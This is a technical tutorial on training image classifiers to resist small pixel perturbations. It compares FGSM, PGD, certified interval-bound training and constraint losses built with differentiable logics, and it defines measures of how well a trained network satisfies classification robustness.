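The simplest method is data augmentation with noise. The program adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel, keeps the label and trains on the result. This adds almost no computation, but when images have hundreds of pixels, it hardly ever finds a point that violates the constraint.

To see why, suppose the score for the correct class is the sum of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers every pixel by ε, so the score falls by 784ε. Uniform noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so most of the changes cancel. The noise on each pixel has variance ε²/3, so the change in the score has variance 784ε²/3 and standard deviation 28ε/√3, or about 16ε.

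Suppose that the prediction changes once the score has fallen by 392ε, half the worst case. A fall of that size is about 24 standard deviations from the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent random numbers, limits its probability to e^−98, or about 3 × 10^−43. Training on all 60,000 MNIST images for 100 passes draws only 6 million noisy copies, so there is practically no chance that any of them is such a point. But such a point is easy to construct by lowering every pixel by slightly more than ε/2.

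The gap widens with the size of the image. For n equal weights, the worst case grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The worst case is about 48 standard deviations from the mean for an MNIST image and 96 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Casadio and colleagues saw the same effect when they measured how often random points in the ball satisfy a constraint. All of the points satisfied standard robustness and more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness, figures they call deceptively high. In their experiments, training with random noise left networks less robust than ordinary training did.

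Random sampling works much better when a few numbers describe the perturbation. A shift combined with a rotation needs only three numbers. Ten values for each give 1,000 combinations, which a program can try in full. Trying two values for each of 784 pixels would take about 10^236 combinations.

### One gradient step: FGSM

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases, so it shows which direction does the most harm. Under ℓ∞, the dual-norm rule says that a linear function rises most when every input moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies this rule to the loss:

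x = x̂ + ε · sign(∇L(N(x̂), y))

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and sign replaces each entry with −1, 0 or 1. The program then clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. FGSM needs one extra forward pass to compute the loss and one extra backward pass to compute the gradient.

For the linear score above, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in one step. For a deep network, it relies on the loss staying roughly linear out to the edge of the ball. Suppose that only one pixel matters and that changing it by δ raises the loss by δ(8 − δ)/16, where δ is in units of 1/255 and ε is 8 in the same units. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 8, where the rise is zero again. It misses the largest rise, which is 1 at δ = 4.

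### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the full update:

δ⁰ = a random point in the ball

δᵗ = proj(δᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇L(N(x̂ + δᵗ⁻¹), y)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection, proj, returns the perturbation to the ball after each step. Under ℓ∞, it replaces any entry above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε. Under ℓ2, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer, and the steps follow the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. (The method "descends" on the negative of the loss, so each step aims to raise the loss.)

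Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 for a radius of 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10. Ten such steps can move a pixel by 20/255, enough to cross the ball. In the one-pixel example, steps of 2 starting from the original image lead to δ = 2 and then to the peak at δ = 4. The random start lets repeated attacks on the same image search different parts of the ball.

Without the projection, PGD would train the network on a different constraint. A pixel that starts at +5/255 and has a positive gradient throughout moves to 7/255 and then to 9/255, which the projection cuts back to 8/255. Casadio and colleagues' formula for PGD repeats FGSM steps of full length ε and omits the projection, so a program that followed it literally could end up 10ε away from the image after ten steps.

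Training on the points that such an attack finds is called adversarial training. Its objective combines a minimum over the network's weights θ with a maximum over the ball:

minimise over θ: the average over (x̂, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(N_θ(x̂ + δ), y) ]

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and the usual weight updates reduce the loss at the point it finds. Most researchers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the true maximum of this loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half throughout the ball, so CR holds. But PGD may miss the maximum, so a low loss at the point it finds does not prove that the loss is low in the rest of the ball.

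PGD's main drawback is the compute it needs, because every step adds another forward and backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### When one-step training collapses

Training with FGSM takes much less compute than training with PGD, but it can suddenly stop working. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network remains accurate against FGSM while its accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero.

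Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, or pass over the training set. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches (a batch is the group of images used for one weight update). Between two saves, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. An engineer watching only clean accuracy and the training loss would think the run was going well.

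A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network using FGSM with a random start. The final network correctly classified 80.80% of clean images, 76.62% of images attacked with FGSM, and none of those attacked with ten-step PGD.

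Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the failure to the fixed length of the FGSM step. Training can reduce the loss by bending the loss surface so that it is low where the step lands, as at δ = 8 in the one-pixel example, but high between the original image and that point. They took a collapsed network that they had trained at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy was still high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a smaller perturbation should be easier to resist.

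*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) identifies "abnormal" adversarial examples, where the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin reports that suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse.

Pan's experiments also suggest why training does not recover by itself. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness to PGD. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back.

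SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, draws a separate random step length for each pixel and lowers the upper limit on these lengths when the loss surface curves strongly. It estimates the curvature by comparing the gradient at the starting point with the gradient at the attacked point. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the comparison adds negligible computation. It can also serve as an early warning, since in one FGSM run the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

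Pan instead resets the weights when robustness drops. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy against ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces the weights with their running average. Pan combines this rule with a one-step method that also keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack.

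The timing of the reset matters a great deal. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The rule also fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average deteriorates along with the weights. Four successful runs are limited evidence, which Pan calculates is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same networks and training settings. The table shows averages of three runs on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. N-FGSM starts from noise that can extend beyond the ball, and LIET removes label information during training. Weight averaging means testing the network with a running average of its weights.

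| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

The one-step methods also use weight averaging, so the last row is the fair comparison for them. LIET came within half a point of that row under AutoAttack and took 37% as long. The figures for plain FGSM overstate how well it works, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. An engineer who kept the final weights instead could end up with a collapsed network.

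One-step methods also transfer less reliably to other datasets. NuAT reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with weight averaging reached 26.90%.

### Generated images

Generative models can supply more training images, but these do not replace an attack. A generated picture of a horse usually lies far outside the ball around any existing training image, so it adds a new ball where training must enforce the constraint. PGD or another method still has to pick the points within each ball.

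Bartoldson and colleagues used ten-step PGD to train a network on 300 million generated CIFAR-10 images. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous best. Training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

The benefit depends on the quality of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, and compared generators with scores from 35.54 down to 1.65. With better images, a network could reach a lower loss for the same amount of computation. It also became better to use more of that computation on extra images and less on a larger network. The ideal number of images grew with the amount of computation to the power 0.27 for the worst generator and 0.43 for one of the best.

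Generated images need correct labels too. If a generator produces an unclear picture and labels it "deer", adversarial training enforces that label throughout the ball around it. Pan and Yao exclude generated data from their benchmark because a very large generated set can blur the boundary between training and test images, which may make networks look more robust than they are.

### Bounds over the whole ball

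Certified training replaces sampled points with a calculation that covers every point in the ball. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes this as running the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. The most common technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), represents that set by a lower and an upper limit for each input and activation.

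The calculation starts with the limits x̂ᵢ − ε and x̂ᵢ + ε for each pixel and proceeds layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit does the reverse. The program applies each ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both limits. At the end, it computes a lower limit for the correct class's score minus each other score. If all these limits are positive, the network satisfies CR at that image.

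The limits are safe but often too wide. Consider a network with one input x and two internal values, h₁ and h₂, both equal to max(0, x). The score for class A is h₁ + 0.1 and the score for class B is h₂, so A always wins by 0.1. At x̂ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, both internal values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.1 for A's lead, because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent when they are always equal. The proof fails even though the network is robust at every radius. With ε = 0.04, the lower limit is 0.02 and the proof succeeds.

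Certified training computes the loss from these pessimistic limits, so it bounds the worst case from the opposite side to PGD:

loss at the PGD point ≤ true maximum over the ball ≤ loss from the bounds

Reducing the loss at the PGD point may not reduce it at a worse point in the ball. Training on the loss from the bounds lowers the true maximum too, but penalises the network for violations that do not exist. To pass, the network has to become simple enough to keep the intervals narrow, which usually lowers its clean accuracy.

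Loose intervals have worked better in training than tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds should reduce this penalty. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the smoother loss they produce. Training on intervals from the start can still be unstable, so engineers typically begin with a small ε and increase it gradually.

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the leading certified methods now combine intervals with adversarial training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare two of them. MTL-IBP adds the two losses with adjustable weights:

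α · (loss from the bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss at the PGD point)

In this formula, α is a weight between 0 and 1, not a step size. SABR uses PGD to find a high-loss point, then computes intervals only for a small box around it. The smaller box gives tighter bounds, but the loss doesn't cover the whole ball, so a verifier has to check the trained network.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction*, divide the range of pixel values into fixed intervals and give the network the two ends of the interval containing each pixel's value. This avoids passing intervals through the layers. A perturbation that keeps every pixel within its interval cannot change the output. The method works with any network design, but a perturbation can still push a pixel near the end of its interval into the next one.

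### Certified training compared with PGD

De Palma trained networks of the same design with either ten-step PGD or a certified method in which the network also learned from the PGD-trained one. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. "Proved" is the share of the first 500 test images for which a verifier proved CR within 600 seconds.

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved |
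|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The 0.0% means that the verifier never completed a proof for the PGD-trained network, so the true share of images at which that network satisfies CR could be anywhere from zero to about 42%. For the certified network, the corresponding range is only about one percentage point wide. At 8/255, however, the certified network's accuracy was 23 points lower than the PGD-trained network's on clean images and almost five points lower under AutoAttack. At 2/255, the gaps were less than seven points and less than three points, respectively.

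Newer certified methods have improved little on older ones at large radii. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with the same search procedure and found that all four, including plain IBP, the oldest, performed about equally well at 8/255. SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly better at 2/255. They also found that tuning settings on the test images, a common practice, had inflated published results. When they tuned on separate images, the trade-offs between clean and proved accuracy were worse in every case.

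### Matching the method to the purpose

PGD with weight averaging is the safest default for an engineer who wants high accuracy under attack and does not need a proof of robustness. One-step training makes sense when computing time is short, and it saves more time on larger tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, PGD with weight averaging took Pan and Yao almost eight hours to reach 19.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, while LIET took just over three hours to reach 19.88%. An engineer who chooses a one-step method should test it against PGD after every epoch, with enough steps to detect a collapse, since Pan's collapsed network still had a robust accuracy of 86% under a three-step attack.

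If the engineer must prove CR for individual images, certified training is worth the loss of clean accuracy, especially at a small radius. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, De Palma's certified network had 3.4 points lower clean accuracy than a PGD-trained network, but the share of images with a proof rose from 17.4% to 32.6%. The proofs also take time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although a shorter time limit per image cut this to 208 hours without changing the comparison.

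Generated images are worth adding to PGD training when there is computing power to spare and the labels are reliable. Random noise is suitable when engineers expect random disturbances in use, or perturbations with only a few parameters, but it is a poor way to enforce classification robustness over a ball of pixel values.

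## Turning the constraint into a loss

Once an attack such as PGD has picked a point in the ball, the training program needs a number that measures how badly the network does there. Classification robustness is only either satisfied or violated. If the loss were 1 at every violation and 0 everywhere else, a small change to the weights would almost never change the loss. Its gradient would therefore be zero almost everywhere, and the training program couldn't use it to tell which way to adjust the weights.

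A usable loss has to fall gradually as the network gets closer to satisfying the constraint. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) starts from the goal of minimising the probability that an image has a counterexample. It replaces the 1 or 0 that records whether each image has one with a graded penalty, which is positive when the network violates the constraint and zero when it satisfies it.

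### Whether arg max rules out a loss

Casadio and colleagues argue that DL2 cannot produce such a penalty for CR because the formula for CR contains arg max, which is not differentiable. They are right about arg max, since its output stays at one class until another class scores higher, then jumps to that class. In their experiments, they therefore trained for CR only indirectly, through data augmentation.

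But CR can do without arg max. "The network predicts 7" means the same as "7 outscores 0, and 7 outscores 1, and so on", which for ten digits makes nine comparisons. Fischer and colleagues give this rewriting in the DL2 paper itself, for searches that look for an input of a chosen class, and Vehicle's tutorial defines CR the same way. Each comparison has a simple penalty, known as a hinge: the amount by which the other class is ahead, or zero if it is behind. The penalty for CR at a point x is then:

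sum over all classes j ≠ y of max(0, N(x)_j − N(x)_y)

Here N(x)_j is the score for class j. Suppose, ignoring the other digits, that a perturbed image labeled 7 gets a score of 2.0 for 7, 2.3 for 9 and 0.1 for 1. The comparison with 9 adds max(0, 2.3 − 2.0) = 0.3 to the penalty, and the comparison with 1 adds max(0, 0.1 − 2.0) = 0, so the total is 0.3. If a training step raises the score for 7 to 2.1 and lowers the score for 9 to 2.2, the penalty falls to 0.1. Arg max returns 9 both before and after the step, so it would not show this improvement.

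The hinge has no derivative where the two scores are equal. ReLU has the same kink at zero, and training programs handle both by assigning a slope at the kink.

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) train networks on CR written as comparisons, using DL2 and several other translations. CR can therefore be used as a loss, even though arg max is an obstacle to one way of writing it. Komendantskaya co-authored both this paper and the one that ruled out such training.

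If 7 and 9 both score 2.0, the penalty is zero, although the strict definition of CR counts a tie as a failure. DL2's rule for strict inequalities adds a constant when the two sides are equal, but a constant has no gradient. A better remedy is to require class y to lead class j by a margin m, using the penalty max(0, N(x)_j + m − N(x)_y). With m = 0.5, the penalty in the example above is 0.8 instead of 0.3. Fischer and colleagues use a similar margin in another constraint, which requires a network given an image of a car to score "truck" above "dog" by a set amount.

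### Strong, standard and Lipschitz robustness

Casadio and colleagues compare CR with three constraints on the scores themselves. Strong classification robustness (SCR) keeps the output for the true class above a threshold η:

SCR(ε, η, x̂): for all x, |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ N(x)_y > η

Standard robustness (SR) limits how far the whole list of outputs may move from its value at the training image:

SR(ε, δ, x̂): for all x, |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

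Lipschitz robustness (LR) makes that limit proportional to the size of the perturbation:

LR(ε, L, x̂): for all x, |x − x̂| ≤ ε ⇒ ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ L|x − x̂|

The double bars stand for a distance between lists of outputs. In the examples below, it is the largest change in any one output.

**LR implies SR.** If LR(ε, L) holds, then for every x in the ball

‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ L|x − x̂| ≤ Lε

so SR(ε, εL) holds. The converse fails for any fixed L. If an output moves by 0.5 when the input moves by 0.001, SR with δ = 1 allows it, but LR with L = 10 allows a move of only 0.01. Casadio and colleagues trained with ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10. Their LR constraint therefore implied SR with δ = 1, ten times tighter than the SR constraint they compared it with, so differences between the two networks may partly reflect the choice of numbers.

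**SCR implies CR if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5.** Probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so if the true class has more than 0.5, every other class has less than 0.5. The implication fails at η = 0.4, because the true class could have 0.42 and another class 0.45. The converse is also false. A network that gives 0.40 to the true class and 0.35 and 0.25 to two others predicts correctly but violates SCR at η = 0.5.

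With η = 0.52, SCR implies CR if the network outputs probabilities, but not if it outputs raw scores. Most classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Casadio and colleagues left softmax out because Marabou could not handle it, and instead limited the raw scores to between −100 and 100 while keeping η = 0.52. A network can then score 3 for the true class and 5 for another, which satisfies SCR but violates CR. In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues also apply SCR to raw scores and note that it does not prevent the label from changing. They call CR the stronger constraint, whereas Casadio and colleagues call SCR stronger. On raw scores, neither implies the other, because a network can also satisfy CR but violate SCR by scoring 0.3 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the others.

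The threshold of 0.52 comes from the DL2 paper, where the constraint applies to the logarithm of the true class's probability. That logarithm is never positive, so no network could keep it above 0.52. The number makes sense only as a threshold on the probability itself, which is how Casadio and colleagues read it.

**CR and SR do not imply each other.** In the earlier example of a hard-to-read 7, the probabilities are 0.51 for 7 and 0.49 for 9. With δ = 0.1, if the probability for 7 ranges from 0.51 to 0.91 over the ball, CR holds but SR fails. If it ranges from 0.49 to 0.51, SR holds but CR fails.

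SR guarantees CR if the true class leads every other class by more than 2δ at the training image, because SR lets the true class's output fall by at most δ and any other output rise by at most δ. With δ = 0.1, a prediction of 0.85 against 0.15 has a large enough lead, but 0.51 against 0.49 does not. The same argument works for LR with a lead of more than 2εL. This may explain why Casadio and colleagues found that their LR-trained networks satisfied CR at more images than their SCR-trained networks did, a result they say their theory does not predict.

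SCR implies SR when the outputs are probabilities, although Casadio and colleagues find no logical link between the two. Under SCR, the true class's probability stays between η and 1, and every other class's probability stays between 0 and 1 − η, so no output can move by more than 1 − η. SCR with η = 0.9 therefore implies SR with δ = 0.1. With η = 0.52, it implies SR only with δ = 0.48, which is too loose to be much use.

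Ordinary adversarial training also fits this scheme, because keeping its worst cross-entropy loss in the ball below −log η is the same as enforcing SCR on the network's probabilities. Casadio and colleagues pair adversarial training with SR instead, but the adversarial training loss compares the network's output with the label, not with its output on the clean image.

### How a differentiable logic builds the penalty

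DL2 belongs to a family of methods called differentiable logics, which translate a formula into a loss piece by piece. Fischer and colleagues use these rules, where P(A) is the penalty for a statement A:

- P(t ≤ t′) = max(t − t′, 0)
- P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B)
- P(A or B) = P(A) · P(B)

A sum of penalties is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if either is, so the total is zero exactly when the network satisfies the formula. DL2 has no separate rule for "not", so it rewrites "not (t ≤ t′)" as "t′ < t" and "not (A and B)" as "not A or not B". According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), it treats "A implies B" as "not A or B".

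An overview table in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps the rules for "and" and "or", and copying them would produce a useless loss. In the example with scores of 2.0, 2.3 and 0.1, multiplying the two penalties gives 0.3 × 0 = 0, so the network would receive no penalty for predicting 9, just because the score for 7 is higher than the score for 1.

The rules give the following penalties at a single point x, ignoring ties:

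| Constraint | Penalty at x | Reference point | Extra number to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | sum over j ≠ y of max(0, N(x)_j − N(x)_y) | the label | none |
| SCR | max(0, η − N(x)_y) | the label | η |
| SR | max(0, ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ − δ) | the output for x̂ | δ |
| LR | max(0, ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ − L\|x − x̂\|) | the output for x̂ | L |

These penalties leave out the ε-ball condition |x − x̂| ≤ ε. In principle DL2 could translate it too, but the attack would then have to minimise a sum of two terms, one for leaving the ball and one for failing to break the constraint. Fischer and colleagues found such sums hard to minimise because the terms differ in size and the attack mostly reduces one of them. They therefore remove the condition from the formula and enforce it with PGD's projection step.

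The attack also needs a gradient, and a hinge may not provide one. If the clean image scores 3.0 for 7, 2.0 for 9 and 0.5 for 1, the CR penalty is zero and stays zero under small changes, so an attack that maximises it has no gradient to follow at the start. Fischer and colleagues avoid this problem by having the attack minimise the penalty for the opposite statement, "9 scores at least as high as 7, or 1 does". That penalty is (3.0 − 2.0) × (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.5, and it falls as the score for 9 or 1 approaches the score for 7. In the 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues, the attack instead maximises the same penalty that training minimises, and they suggest vanishing gradients as one reason for DL2's weaker results there. An engineer can also run the attack on the cross-entropy loss and keep the hinge for training.

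A penalty of exactly zero shows that the constraint holds at one point, but Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the loss is never exactly zero in practice. A small penalty is hard to interpret because its size depends on the scale of the network's scores. If the network divides all its scores by 100, the penalty in the example drops from 0.3 to 0.003, but the prediction is still 9. SR has the same weakness, because smaller scores also change less when the image is perturbed.

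Adding the hinges is only one way to express the "and" that joins the comparisons in CR. Taking the largest hinge would also give zero exactly when CR holds, but of the wrong classes, only the strongest would receive a gradient, even if another were close behind. With the sum, every violated comparison contributes, but stating the same comparison twice doubles its weight. Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas showing that no way of combining two numbers can ignore repetition, give the same result however the terms are grouped, and always respond to both inputs, all at once.

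Their own logic, QLL, gives up the first of these properties and combines the comparisons with a soft maximum:

(1/p) · log( sum over all classes k of e^(p(N(x)_k − N(x)_y)) )

The number p controls how closely the loss follows the true maximum. For the scores 2.0, 2.3 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.92 at p = 1 and 0.34 at p = 5, and it approaches 0.3 as p grows. The loss never becomes flat, so the attack and the training step always have a gradient. The sum includes the true class, which contributes e^0 = 1, so at p = 1 the formula is exactly the cross-entropy loss. Adversarial training with cross-entropy therefore already trains on CR, and QLL generalises it.

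### Weighting the two losses

Engineers rarely train on the constraint alone. Casadio and colleagues add its penalty L_C to the ordinary loss L:

L* = αL + βL_C

They use α = 1 and β = 0.2. If the ordinary loss on the clean image is 0.40 and the penalty at the attacked point is 0.30, the total is 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46. For their own robustness constraint, Fischer and colleagues use a weight of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A weight chosen for one constraint does not carry over to another, because a penalty on probabilities is at most 1 while a penalty on raw scores can be in the hundreds.

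Each loss influences the weights through its gradient, so the lengths of the two gradients matter more than the values of the losses. In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues fix the weight of the ordinary loss at 1 and recompute the weight λ of the penalty during training:

λ = 0.5 · ‖gradient of L‖ / ‖gradient of L_C‖

If the ordinary loss has a gradient of length 2 and the penalty has one of length 10, λ is 0.1, and the weighted penalty contributes a gradient of length 1, half that of the ordinary loss. This scaling makes comparisons between logics fairer, since no logic gains an advantage from producing larger numbers. Near the end of training, however, if only slight violations remain and the penalty's gradient shrinks to 0.01 while the ordinary loss's is still 2, the formula gives λ = 100. With a hinge, the penalty's gradient can reach zero, which makes the formula undefined.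 A program therefore needs an upper limit on λ. The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues uses GradNorm, an existing algorithm that adjusts the loss weights during training.

Balancing the gradients removes the need to search for β by hand, but it does not determine how often the trained network will violate the constraint.

### Robustness as a hard constraint

Constrained optimisation lets the engineer state the acceptable level of violation directly, for example "minimise the ordinary loss, subject to an average penalty of at most 0.05". Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend this approach for non-negotiable requirements. They argue that lowering the penalty's weight relaxes a requirement just as raising the permitted level does, but can be mistaken for routine tuning.

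They also show that a weighted sum can miss the right answer at every weight. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most, say, 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Minimising cos x + c · sin x never gives this solution. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and for c above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is further below the limit than necessary and cos x is larger than it has to be.

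This objection does not apply to hinge penalties, which penalise only violations, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods. With the hinge, the sum becomes cos x + c · max(0, sin x − 0.5). It equals about 0.87 at π/6 for any weight c, and 0.5c at π/2. Once c exceeds about 1.73, the minimum is at π/6, the correct solution. Any sufficiently large weight therefore works, but nobody knows in advance how large it must be for a neural network, and a fixed β of 0.2 may well be too small.

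The Lagrangian method finds the weight during training. After each step, the program updates it as follows:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (penalty − permitted penalty))

With a step size of 0.1, a penalty of 0.30 and a permitted level of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.025. When the penalty drops below 0.05, the weight falls and accuracy counts for more in training. The permitted level should be above zero because a hinge penalty is never negative, so with a level of zero the weight could never fall. It would grow without limit if the penalty also required a positive lead and the balls around two images with different labels overlapped, because no network could then bring both images' penalties to zero. The basic update can also be unstable. In the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues recover the solution only by adding a controller that damps changes in the weight.

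*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) swaps the objective and the constraint, minimising the worst-case loss over the ball while keeping the average loss on clean images below a level ρ. This suits an engineer who knows how much clean accuracy the application needs and wants as much robustness as possible while meeting that requirement. The clean loss can also be measured directly on any batch, whereas the worst-case loss can only be estimated with an attack.

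"Hard" describes how the engineer states the problem and does not guarantee that the trained classifier meets the constraint. If the attack misses the worst point, the program will treat the constraint as satisfied when it is not. Ramirez and colleagues add that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

### The label or the network's own output

CR and SCR compare the perturbed output with the label, while SR and LR compare it with the network's output on the clean image. The choice matters most for images the network misclassifies. The table shows an image labelled 7 that the network classifies as a 1, and two perturbed copies. The scores are raw, and δ is 0.5.

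| Image | Score for 1 | Score for 7 | CR penalty | SR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Copy A | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Copy B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The network makes the same mistake on copy A. The CR penalty pushes the output for the copy towards 7, and the SR penalty does nothing because the output has hardly moved. Casadio and colleagues prefer this separation of goals, in which β controls stability and α controls accuracy.

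Copy B shows the drawback of their preference. The network classifies this perturbed image correctly, but SR penalises it because the output differs from the wrong output on the original. The gradient pulls the two outputs together, which can mean raising the score for 7 on the original or lowering it on the copy. If the program treats the original output as fixed, the gradient can only pull the copy's output towards the wrong one.

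Comparing with the network's own output on the clean image works better once the ordinary loss has corrected that prediction. The stability penalty then extends the correction to the rest of the ball, and a lead of more than 2δ for the correct class on the clean image guarantees CR. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, combines the two terms in a similar way.

SCR can use the network's own prediction as its reference, although Casadio and colleagues say it cannot because finding that prediction takes arg max. The program can compute the predicted class on the clean image, store it as a fixed number and use it like a label, since only the scores need gradients. The same substitution works for CR, though for a misclassified image it would train the network to predict the wrong class throughout the ball.

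SR has the advantage when the label is wrong, because a CR penalty enforces the false label at every point the attack finds in the ball, while SR training uses it only in the ordinary loss on the clean image. An engineer who wants CR can therefore use the label directly if the labels are reliable, which avoids choosing δ, but the network's own output is the safer reference if they are doubtful.

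## Checking whether a trained network satisfies the constraint

A constraint loss near zero at the end of training reflects only the points the attack picked. To measure how well the network satisfies classification robustness, an engineer needs held-out images and a way to search the balls around them. Casadio and colleagues define three measures, which differ in how thoroughly they search.

### Three measures of compliance

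Let X be a set of images, B(x̂, ε) the ball of radius ε around the image x̂, and P(x) the requirement at a single point x. For classification robustness (CR), P(x) means "the network predicts y for x". 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Constraint satisfaction: CSat = average over x̂ in X of 1[P(x) for every x in B(x̂, ε)]

Constraint security: CSec = average over x̂ in X of 1[P(A(x̂))]

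Constraint accuracy: CAcc = average over x̂ in X of (1/n) · (1[P(x₁)] + ... + 1[P(xₙ)])

In the second formula, A(x̂) is the point that an attack such as PGD returns. In the third, x₁ to xₙ are random points from the ball. For CR, constraint security is the same as robust accuracy under the chosen attack. (The DL2 paper uses "constraint accuracy" for what Casadio and colleagues call constraint security, so the names need care when comparing papers.)

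Suppose a test set has two images. The network satisfies the constraint everywhere in the ball around the first image but violates it in a thousandth of the volume of the ball around the second. Constraint satisfaction is 50%. Constraint security is 50% if the attack finds the violating region and 100% if it doesn't. Constraint accuracy is about 99.95%.

If an attack stays inside the ball and succeeds, the image violates CR. An attack can also fail when a violation exists, so constraint security is only an upper bound on constraint satisfaction, the share of images that satisfy CR.

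Constraint accuracy estimates how often a random disturbance would cause a violation. If 1,000 random points from one ball all satisfy the constraint, an engineer can be 95% confident that violations fill less than 0.3% of the ball. That may be enough for a camera with random noise, if the noise resembles the sampled points. It gives almost no assurance against an adversary, because the worst points in a ball of images can be practically impossible to find by random sampling, as the earlier calculation for random noise showed.

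### Why AutoAttack is the usual attack test

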